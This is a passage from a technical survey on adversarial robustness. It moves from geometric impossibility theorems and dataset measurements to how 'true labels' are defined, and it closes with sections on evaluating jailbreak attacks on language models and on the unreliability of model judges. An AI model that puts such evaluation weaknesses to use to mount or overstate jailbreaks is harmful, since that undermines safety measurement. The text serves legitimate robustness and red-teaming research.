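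"Vulnerable" means that the theorem gives a high risk when the budget is large enough.

### Near a boundary or near a mistake

Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. prove that most inputs lie near a boundary between answers, but not that most inputs lie near a mistake. A perfect classifier's boundary is the true one, so the change of answer there is correct.

The same applies to tasks other than the half spheres. If a task meets the density condition for class k, and the region with true label k fills at most half of the space, then Shafahi and colleagues' theorem can be applied to h = c. It shows that most inputs of the class have a neighbour with a different true label, so truth proximity fails for most of the class at that budget. One therefore cannot consistently assume that small changes preserve the true label and also use this theorem to argue that every classifier is vulnerable to them.

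The definition also affects whether better generalization helps. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an early version of the concentric-spheres paper, argues that such impossibility results would not rule out a defence, but would mean that a successful one needs better generalization. This is true of theorems that assume the classifier makes some errors, but not of the corrupted-instance risk on the half spheres, where replacing the constant classifier with the perfect one raises the risk from 50% to 99.8%.

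The reply that training hardly ever achieves h = c is strong for the half spheres. Suppose h divides the sphere along an equator slightly tilted from the true one. Its errors lie in the thin wedges between the two equators. A third equator runs halfway between them, and h is wrong almost everywhere along it. Since 99.8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of that equator, the error-region risk is at least 99.8%. This holds for any nonzero tilt, even one so small that h errs on one input in a billion, although the risk is zero when there is no tilt.

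So being near a boundary implies being near a mistake only if h and c disagree along that boundary, and the theorems about boundaries do not show that they do. Unlike the mistake about the panda, the mistakes in this example lie in a thin region where a small change to the input can change the true label.

### The authors' readings of "inevitable"

Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. They also list ways around their theorems: the classes might have extremely high densities, attacks might be too hard to compute, or the classifier might be allowed to answer "don't know". Such a classifier would not have to divide the whole space among the classes, but an attacker could then push images into the "don't know" region.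 They still suspect that, for complex images, the limits are far worse than intuition suggests.

Fawzi and colleagues treat their bound as an upper limit against which to measure the robustness of real classifiers, and note that it would apply to human vision too. Dohmatob (2018) makes the stronger claim that any classifier with "even a bit of accuracy" is vulnerable on a broad class of data distributions, although the theorem excludes perfect classifiers. Dohmatob also suggests that the usual rules may give attackers too much freedom, and that more careful constraints could make the result less pessimistic.

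## Whether real images meet the theorems' conditions

The theorems about boundaries hold for every classifier, including a person who sorts photographs. If photographs met the theorems' conditions, most pictures of cats would need only a tiny change for people to call them something else. That doesn't match experience, which suggests that photographs do not meet the conditions.

### The argument from human robustness

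The argument has three premises:

1. People supply the true labels in image tasks, so c is human judgement.
2. Within some budget ε, c almost never changes around a photograph.
3. If photographs met the conditions of a boundary theorem at budget ε, most of them would have a neighbour within ε that c labels differently, because the theorem applies to c too.

It follows that photographs do not meet those conditions at that budget.

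*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist, and notes that people also generate the datasets' "ground truth". If people supply the true labels, they classify accurately by definition, and only their robustness is an empirical claim. That claim is very plausible at the perturbation budget of the panda example but false at a budget large enough to paint one animal over another, so the conclusion that such classifiers exist holds only for small budgets.

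As *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* summarises them, the theorems are about points spread evenly over a space such as a sphere, ball or cube, and photographs may not be spread this way. The version by Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to a class if its label covers more than half of the space or if its density is sharply peaked. Most points in image space look like static, which people would not call a cat or a dog, so ordinary classes cover much less than half of the space and their densities must be sharply peaked.

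This argument does not work against the AAAI theorem. That theorem predicts nothing about a classifier without errors, so human robustness cannot contradict it.

If labels are stable, photographs of all classes together are not concentrated at budget ε. With ten equally common classes, for example, five of them hold half the probability, and expanding that half by ε adds almost nothing. Photographs of a single class, such as cats, might still be concentrated. The two concentric spheres together were not concentrated at budgets below the gap between them, but each sphere was concentrated by itself, so networks with a measurable error rate still had errors close to typical points. Human labels can't show whether photographs of cats are concentrated in the same way, because c gives them all the same label.

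Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this for a family of tasks in which the label is an unknown function of the signs of several features. A change smaller than 1 cannot flip those signs, so a classifier that computes the function is perfectly accurate and robust. Another feature has the same sign as the label, but a small change can flip its sign. A linear classifier that uses only this feature gets every test input right. Under attack, however, every learning algorithm has an average accuracy below 51% across the family.

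### Robustness and small volumes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the argument from human robustness into a theorem. They use the corrupted-instance definition and inputs in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose some classifier has a risk of at most δ at Euclidean budget ε. Then for at least one class k there is a set S that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has a volume of at most

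C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region in which the classifier answers k. If there are K equally common classes, the same is true of every class with Kδ in place of δ.

Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is nearly the opposite property. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localized".

For the proof, let S be the set of inputs for which the classifier answers k everywhere within distance ε of the input. S is what remains of region k after removing a layer of thickness ε from its surface. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a result about the volumes of expanded sets, this layer contains almost all of the region's volume in high dimensions.

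A CIFAR-10 image is a list of n = 3,072 numbers, so for ε = 0.03 the factor e^(−nε) is about 10⁻⁴⁰. In that many dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 3% leaves an even smaller share of its volume, so a class can be localized and still be spread widely across the space.

The theorem also covers trivially robust classifiers. If 95% of the inputs are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a risk of only 5%. Region k is then the whole ball, and the theorem implies only that most dogs lie away from the ball's edge, which Pal and colleagues had already assumed.

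Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add the condition that inputs from one class rarely fall within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier then exists, and it assigns label k to every input within ε of class k's set.

They give an example on a sphere. Class 1 points lie at a distance from a fixed point P that is uniformly random between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the classes are equally common. The density of class 1 is unbounded near P, so the bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for that class. The classifier that separates the classes exactly is robust. Its risk at budget 0.01 is about 5%, because an attacker can move only a tenth of class 1 across the boundary and, in high dimensions, almost none of class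 2.

The error-region bound still applies to class 2 in this example. In 1,001 dimensions, if a classifier mislabels 1% of class 2, the average distance from a class 2 input to the nearest error is at most about 0.07. So a robust classifier can exist on a task where nearly every classifier with a measurable error rate on class 2 is vulnerable.

Pal and colleagues infer from human robustness that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet might be localized, but they do not measure this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider localization generally intractable to measure for real images. They add that if classes are localized, the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems fail, but robustness is still not guaranteed.

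### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The table gives the smallest distances they found, in the maximum norm.

| Dataset | From a test image to a training image of another class | Between training images of different classes | Usual budget |
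|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 brightness steps in some pixel value. The other datasets had a few exceptions. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels and one very noisy image. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

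They also proved that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate and robust up to distance r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. After a change smaller than r, an input is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of an adversarial change.

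The pairing bound in Dohmatob's slides is zero for these samples at the usual perturbation limits, because no two images with different labels are close enough for an attacker to move both to the same point. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in such data, and attribute it to current training methods.

However, the theorem requires a gap between whole classes, and the table describes only samples from them. In high dimensions, the gap between samples can be much larger than the gap between classes. On the 500-dimensional sphere, for example, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the true classes were the sphere's northern and southern halves, this sample would look very well separated, even though the classes touch and about 97% of all points on the sphere lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

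Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, but reply that any images close to another class must be rare, since the test sets contain none. The half spheres weaken this reply, because close pairs are also rare in a sample of that sphere, yet nearly every point on it has a close neighbour in the other class. The gap between classes is convincing for photographs because people still see a cat when a picture of one is slightly altered, which is again the argument from human robustness.

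### Estimating concentration from samples

The AAAI theorem depends only on how fast sets expand, which researchers can estimate without knowing c. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for the set of images that expands least among all sets with at least a given probability, such as 5%. A classifier with that set as its error region would be as robust as any with an error of at least 5%. They call this best possible robustness the intrinsic robustness of the task.

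Nobody knows the probability distribution of photographs, and nobody can search through all possible sets, so Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the distribution with a sample and searched only simple sets. For the maximum norm, each set was everything outside a limited number of boxes. Very flexible sets would overfit the sample, and when the researchers tried sets defined by neural networks, the results did not carry over to new images. They proved that their estimate converges to the true value if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates.

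The search puts boxes around dense clusters of images and treats everything outside them as the error region. A region that included part of a dense cluster would quickly expand to cover the rest of it.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched half-spaces instead. A half-space contains every image for which a weighted sum of the pixel values is below some threshold. The images within the budget of a half-space form another half-space, so their share is easy to compute. For normally distributed data, half-spaces also expand least among sets of equal probability under the Euclidean norm and, if the data varies equally in all directions, under the maximum norm.

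Prescott and colleagues first checked the method on 784-dimensional normal data, for which they knew the answer. The smallest possible expansion of a set with half the probability was 84.13%, and they found one of 84.18%. The box method could not find any set whose expansion left something out. On images, the two methods gave these results on held-out data:

| Dataset and budget | Boxes: region → expansion | Half-spaces: region → expansion |
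|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Apart from sampling error, each expansion is an upper limit on the smallest possible one, because a better search might find a set that grows more slowly. The half-space result for CIFAR-10 therefore implies an intrinsic robustness of at least about 93.7% for classifiers with an error of at least 5%, whose robustness cannot exceed 95% in any case.

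Average brightness barely varies among images of random pixels, but it varies much more among photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If the error region were the darkest 5% of photographs, a change of 8/255 per pixel would move only those just above the brightness threshold into the region. Prescott and colleagues search for weighted sums of pixel values that vary widely in this way.

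The half-space also grows by only about one percentage point on average within the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which are equally common. This shows that a typical class by itself is not strongly concentrated at this budget, which the argument from human robustness does not show.

Trained networks do much worse than these limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their box estimates with adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered by an attack. On CIFAR-10, a network with an error of 12.70% had an adversarial risk of 52.96%, against an estimate of 29.21% for a region of similar size. On MNIST the gap was small under the box method, 10.70% against 8.28%, but the half-space estimates are far lower. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network described in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* has an error of 5.22%, the same as the half-space, and a robust accuracy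 of 0%. (The attacks count answers that differ from the original label, so the comparison assumes truth proximity.)

Both papers conclude that concentration of the data does not explain the vulnerability of current networks, but neither provides a robust classifier. The classifier behind the estimate gives the true label outside the half-space and a wrong label inside it, so building it requires the true labeling function c, and it might not be learnable. The search also does not account for which images a classifier is likely to get wrong. Later estimates factor in how much people disagree about each image.

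### Errors in random noise

Noisy copies of a single photograph are concentrated, even if photographs in general are not. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel of an image. They assumed that the noise does not change the true label.

If the boundary of the error region is flat and the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

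σ · z(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary, noise-based and adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. The distance to that error was close to the prediction for most images, but the fit was looser for individual images. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

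The isoperimetric inequality does not require a flat boundary. It implies that if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within σ · z(μ) of an error. Five networks came close to this limit, so they were about as robust around noisy images as their error rates allowed. In this setting, the conditions of the error-region theorem hold for real images, but its conclusion concerns noisy copies. The clean photograph lies at the centre of the noise, far from a typical copy, and the theorem does not guarantee an error near it.

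Networks do make errors on noisy images, as this argument requires. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For all errors to be at least 0.5 away from a clean image, a network with a flat boundary would need an error rate of no more than about three in ten million at σ = 0.1. Contrary to the general pattern, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes better but did not improve in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is not flat.

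Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, started from the same flat-boundary geometry but emphasised how rarely noise causes an error. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and an attack succeeded on 90% of test images in the median case. They then tested 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack, only 2.6% of these images were misclassified at least once. At ten times the length, 41% were.

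The two papers agree that an adversarial example can be very close to an image even when the error rate is too low for a modest test to detect. But for a flat boundary, the formula predicts that only about three images in 100,000 should fail at ten times the attack's length, far below the 41%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed closer errors.

### Everything a network calls a cat

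In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli look for the cause of adversarial examples in the classifier rather than in the data. For each class, they consider every possible image that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9, including images that look like static.

To sample this region, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio,

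(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If all 3,072 directions vary equally, the ratio is 3,072, and if only one varies, it is 1. They also use an estimate based on each sample's two nearest neighbours, which is a lower bound when the dimension is high.

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio is about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates are at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeds 130,000 out of 150,528 possible dimensions. Results are similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its region for a string of random letters has about the same dimension as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

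Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. They predicted that more robust networks have regions of lower dimension and that lower-dimensional regions lie further from random starting points, and they confirmed both predictions on 18 networks. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, far above the figure for natural images.

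The predictions are not independent, however. The samples start as noise that varies equally in every direction. If the region is close to every starting point, the samples barely move and keep nearly the full dimension of the noise. The correlation is real but doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues derive a causal link only in a simplified model where each region is an ellipsoid.

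The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's region contains everything the network classifies as a cat, while the human figure comes from photographs of cats. People would recognize cats in many images outside any dataset, including slightly altered photographs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that even if natural images form a low-dimensional surface, the set of all points within ε of it has the full dimension of the space. So if people's labels are stable within ε, the set of images they would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions.

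The participation ratio is less sensitive to this, because it measures how the samples spread out. If the natural images of a class have a ratio of 10, adding noise with a tenth of their total variance raises it to only about 12, and adding noise with as much variance as the images raises it to about 40. A large gap would probably remain if people's region included noisy photographs. But that region would also have to include drawings, silhouettes and anything else that people call a cat, and nobody has sampled that set.

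Salvatore and colleagues also infer that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. That does not follow if both sets of images have full dimension, in which case one would have to compare their volumes directly. The samples are better evidence of a mismatch, since nearly all of them look like noise to a person although the network is at least 90% confident in its label. The exceptions come from the most robust networks. One with a robust accuracy of 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

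## Who or what supplies the true label

Comparing the images that a network calls a cat with those that people would call a cat takes for granted that people's answers are the right ones. On the spheres and the bit strings, a formula gives the true label. On other tasks, someone has to choose what plays the role of c. These are the main candidates:

| Candidate for c | Does it label every input in the ball? | Can anyone consult it? | Can it be wrong? |
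|---|---|---|---|
| One person with unlimited time | Only inputs the person recognises | Yes, one input at a time | Only by some other standard |
| Majority of annotators | Only inputs on which most of them agree | Yes, at a higher cost | Only by some other standard |
| Process that generated the data | Only inputs it produced | If someone recorded the label | No, but the record can be |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | Only inputs that D can produce | Only if D is known | Yes, about single inputs |
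| Behaviour of a program | Only inputs that are working files | Yes, slowly | A test run can miss something |
| Written rubric | Any text, with unclear cases | Yes, through a person or a model | Whoever applies it can be |

### Inputs without a true label

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) criticises earlier definitions for leaving out the oracle, which it defines as a decision process that generates the true labels for one task, with finite knowledge and no noise. It calls x′ an adversarial example of x if the classifier h labels the two differently, the oracle labels them the same, and they look similar to the oracle. For example, a person reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background, so the image looks almost the same to them after a few background pixels are changed.

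Later papers define the oracle on different sets of inputs. *AT-GAN* (2019) assumes an oracle that labels every possible input correctly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines it only on images that look realistic to people, and counts any such image as adversarial if h and c give it different labels, whether or not it resembles an original. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends the oracle to any image with a recognisable class, so a crude drawing of a cat has a true label even though it doesn't look like a photograph.

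The choice matters for images that look like static. If c is undefined for them, a network that labels static a cat with high confidence has produced a strange output but not an error. If c covers every input, one label from the fixed list must be correct for static, even though none fits. The AAAI theorem holds either way because it depends only on the probability of the error region.

### Votes and intended labels

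Song and colleagues used a majority vote as the true label. Five online workers looked at each image and chose one of the possible labels or "N/A", which meant that the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. Song and colleagues tested this procedure by having workers label MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels. The comparison doesn't show whether the workers or the dataset was wrong in the other 0.4%. Five votes split among ten digits and "N/A" may also produce no majority.

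The same study compares the vote with another candidate for c, the process that generated the data. The images came from a generator that took a digit as input, so each had an intended label. Song and colleagues selected images that a classifier labelled differently from the intended digit, then asked the workers which digit each image showed. For two classifiers with proven resistance to small changes, the workers chose the intended digit on 86.6% and 88.8% of the images. Among images intended as a 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%. The classifier is wrong on every one of the selected images if c is the intended label, but it may be right on more than a tenth of them if c is the vote. The selection favoured images that the generator had rendered badly, so they were not typical of its output.

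For a photograph, the generating process includes the object in front of the camera. Viewers who disagree about the label can use that object to settle the dispute, but it determines the label of the original photograph only. Researchers who give an altered copy the same label are using c(x), as in the corrupted-instance definition.

### The most probable label

The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable label given the input. It depends only on how inputs and labels are distributed, which makes it look more objective than a vote. But computing it requires knowing that distribution, and nobody knows it for photographs. It can also be wrong about individual inputs. If the only available feature matches the label 70% of the time, it errs on 30% of inputs.

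More seriously, the distribution does not determine the classifier's answers on inputs that never occur. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a Bayes-optimal classifier can match the truth on all possible data and still have adversarial examples elsewhere. For instance, once D no longer produced 5 or 6 in the ten-input example, the true labelling function and a classifier that was wrong only on 6 were both Bayes-optimal. The two dictators were also both Bayes-optimal. Even on inputs that do occur, the classifier may not be unique if two labels are equally probable, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes.

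Using the Bayes-optimal classifier as c can also penalise the classifier that is best under attack. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) warns that these two classifiers may differ considerably. In an example from *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022), the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors and switches class where the first coordinate passes 0.5. The best classifier against an attacker with a small budget ε switches at 0.5 − ε. If c is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the robust one is wrong wherever the first coordinate is between 0.5 − ε and 0.5.

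### Human robustness by stipulation

If c is human judgement, people have zero error-region risk by definition. If an altered photograph of a cat looks like a dog to everyone, its true label by this standard is "dog", and a network that still classifies it as "cat" is wrong.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". It notes that attacks can make even networks with better-than-human accuracy perform far worse than the least informed person. That drop is an empirical finding, but a network can be more accurate than people only if something other than those people's answers determines the right label. A fair comparison has to judge people's answers to altered images by that same standard.

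People can fail under the other two definitions because they may answer differently when they see x and x′. The argument from human robustness in the previous section depends on people's answers staying the same within a small budget, which experiments can test.

### Misleading people who have little time

Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for a moment and judged each answer against the label of the clean image. They expected a person with unlimited time to give the altered image that same label.

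In the experiment, 38 people chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten random patterns, and people then had about two seconds to answer. Some pictures were clean, and others had been altered so that ten networks would all give the opposite answer. In a control condition, the researchers flipped the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which disturbed the pixels just as much. The unflipped alterations fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, whereas the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on no more than about 1.5% of images.

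| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate on altered than on clean pictures | Less accurate on altered than on control pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

People might do worse on the altered pictures than on clean ones only because the image quality is poorer. The flipped control addresses that objection, but the number of people who did worse is less decisive there. If flipping made no difference, at least 22 of 35 people would do worse on the altered pictures by chance about 9% of the time. The average over all trials is stronger evidence, with a clear difference for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and a borderline one for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

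In another condition, both of the available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they picked the targeted animal or vegetable more than half the time. This result doesn't depend on any true label, because it concerns only which of two wrong answers people gave.

The claim that people made more mistakes does depend on the second standard, which Elsayed and colleagues tested much less thoroughly. They emailed 13 participants a picture of a spider that people often took for a snake at a glance, and asked them to judge it without a time limit. For the other pictures, they invite readers to look for themselves. They also show a cat, not used in the experiment, that looks like a dog after alteration even on long inspection. A person with unlimited time can't tell whether that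 alteration has fooled the viewer or changed the class. Elsayed and colleagues accept that any study of fooling people without a time limit would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

Diochnos and colleagues remark that the pictures are so confusing that "I do not know" is a plausible answer, which the two buttons did not allow. They compare this to learning-theory models in which the source of labels may decline to answer.

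The experiment also doesn't show why extra time helps. People who look for longer may be fundamentally more robust, or they may be just as vulnerable to images designed for them but not fooled by images designed for networks. An attacker can compute how a network's output depends on each pixel, but nobody can do this for a brain, so no one has tested people against the kind of attack routinely used on networks.

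### What a program does

For malicious software, the true label can be a fact about the software's behaviour. Wang, Gao and Qi describe an earlier study of harmful PDF files that used such an oracle. The oracle opened each altered file in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and recorded what the file did, including its calls to the network. If the record matched that of the original, the altered file was still malicious, regardless of a classifier's output. Running every file this way takes a lot of time and computing power, which is why people use learned classifiers.

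This oracle labels a file by running it, so the label does not depend on human opinion and can contradict it. The label can still be wrong, because the file may behave differently under other conditions, such as with other software installed.

Another difficulty is that the ball can contain points that match no real input. Many classifiers receive only a list of features, such as which functions a program calls, and a researcher can change entries in that list without building a program to match. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) stresses that there is no clear way to get from such a list back to a real program. It therefore requires an altered program to exist, keep its original behaviour and look plausible. By its count, about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many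 of those worked only with feature lists. *StratDef* (2022) also warns that altered malware samples may not always function. A list that no program matches has no behaviour, so it has no true label. If an altered file has stopped working, a classifier that labels it harmless may be right.

### Whether a changed sentence means the same

An altered photograph can be indistinguishable from the original, but a reader can always see that a word has changed. Researchers working on text therefore usually require x′ to keep the meaning of x, in the hope that the true label stays the same. This usually works for film reviews, but not for every task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label.

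*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that people still classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity, since two sentences that differ by a few words can seem similar but mean different things. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. Texts from the 2018 method averaged 2.70, and those from a later method 3.28. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 32% of the 2018 method's texts and 50% of the later method's.

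In one example, a review praising a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a complaint about a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. This is a successful attack if success is measured by changed predictions, but many readers would agree with the new answer.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the later method's automatic checks until people generally agreed that the meaning had survived. On three sets of reviews, the average rating rose from between 3.05 and 3.41 to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate fell sharply on all five datasets they tried:

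| Dataset | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task on more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the lost successes were real, because strict automatic checks also reject some changes that readers would accept. The true rate for meaning-preserving changes could therefore be higher than the rate in the last column. Still, the checks had a larger effect than the choice of search method. The later method's reported results were better than the 2018 method's because its rules about what counted as the same meaning were less strict. Under identical checks, the 2018 search did slightly better, at 12.0% against 10.6% on the short reviews.

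A rating of this kind compares x′ with x, so it tests truth proximity for one pair of texts and does not give c(x′) directly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic measures with human judgements and also found that most attacks fooled the classifier but produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

### Harmful answers from language models

The true label is harder to supply for attacks that try to get a harmful answer out of a language model than for film reviews, whose sentiment most readers can name. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker also has no original input to stay close to, since developers want no harmful answers to any prompt. The only part of the error-region condition that still applies is a judgment of whether the model's output is harmful.

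Early studies decided whether an output was harmful by searching it for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because a model's vague concept of harm then defines the property under study. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while making the same errors as the judge. Using human judges does not easily solve the problem, because non-experts also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

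A written rubric replaces "harmful" with something easier to check, but different rubrics define different functions c. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) scores responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts partial compliance or above as harmful. Because this rubric grades willingness to comply, instructions that would fail in practice still count as harmful. A rubric that graded real danger would label the same instructions harmless. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated evaluators with human labels and counts "partially successful" attacks as successes. Counting them as failures would change the evaluators' measured accuracy even though their answers stayed the same.

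### How reliable the judges are

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 outputs from four language models under attack, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample in which half the outputs were harmful according to the human labels. Three of these judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

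Those figures describe a hard sample. It leaves out everything that the first judge passed as safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Several other studies from 2026 report much better agreement. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had people and model judges score 80 examples from 1 to 5. A judge and a person gave a final response exactly the same score 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (84.3%). *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with one annotator on 185 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

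κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is much more common. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of counselling dialogues, reports that a model and human annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of cases, but with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. At 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.35, raters assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 69% of the time. Agreement also depends on the judge. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one judge matched human labels with an accuracy of 82% and a kappa of 0.64, while another had an accuracy of 69% and a kappa of 0.34.

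A judge is a classifier with an error region, so it can do well on typical outputs and still do badly on those that an attack produces. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent. An evaluation that collects 100 harmless outputs and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them will report a success 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms.

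*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains how such reversals happen. Let α be an attack's true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge flags, and f the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Then

reported success rate = α·t + (1 − α)·f.

Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 30% and 20%, and a judge catches 90% of real successes. If it also counts 5% of the first attack's failures and 30% of the second's as successes, the reported rates are 30.5% and 42%, and the weaker attack looks stronger.

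Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that when all the other judges were wrong about an output, each of the same three judges was right only 17% to 30% of the time. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), two of them small models, were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, whereas three coin tosses would be unanimous 25% of the time if every question had two possible answers. Their majority vote still supplied the label for the paper's main results. Without human labels, researchers can measure only how consistently judges agree with one another, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for six criteria of safety.

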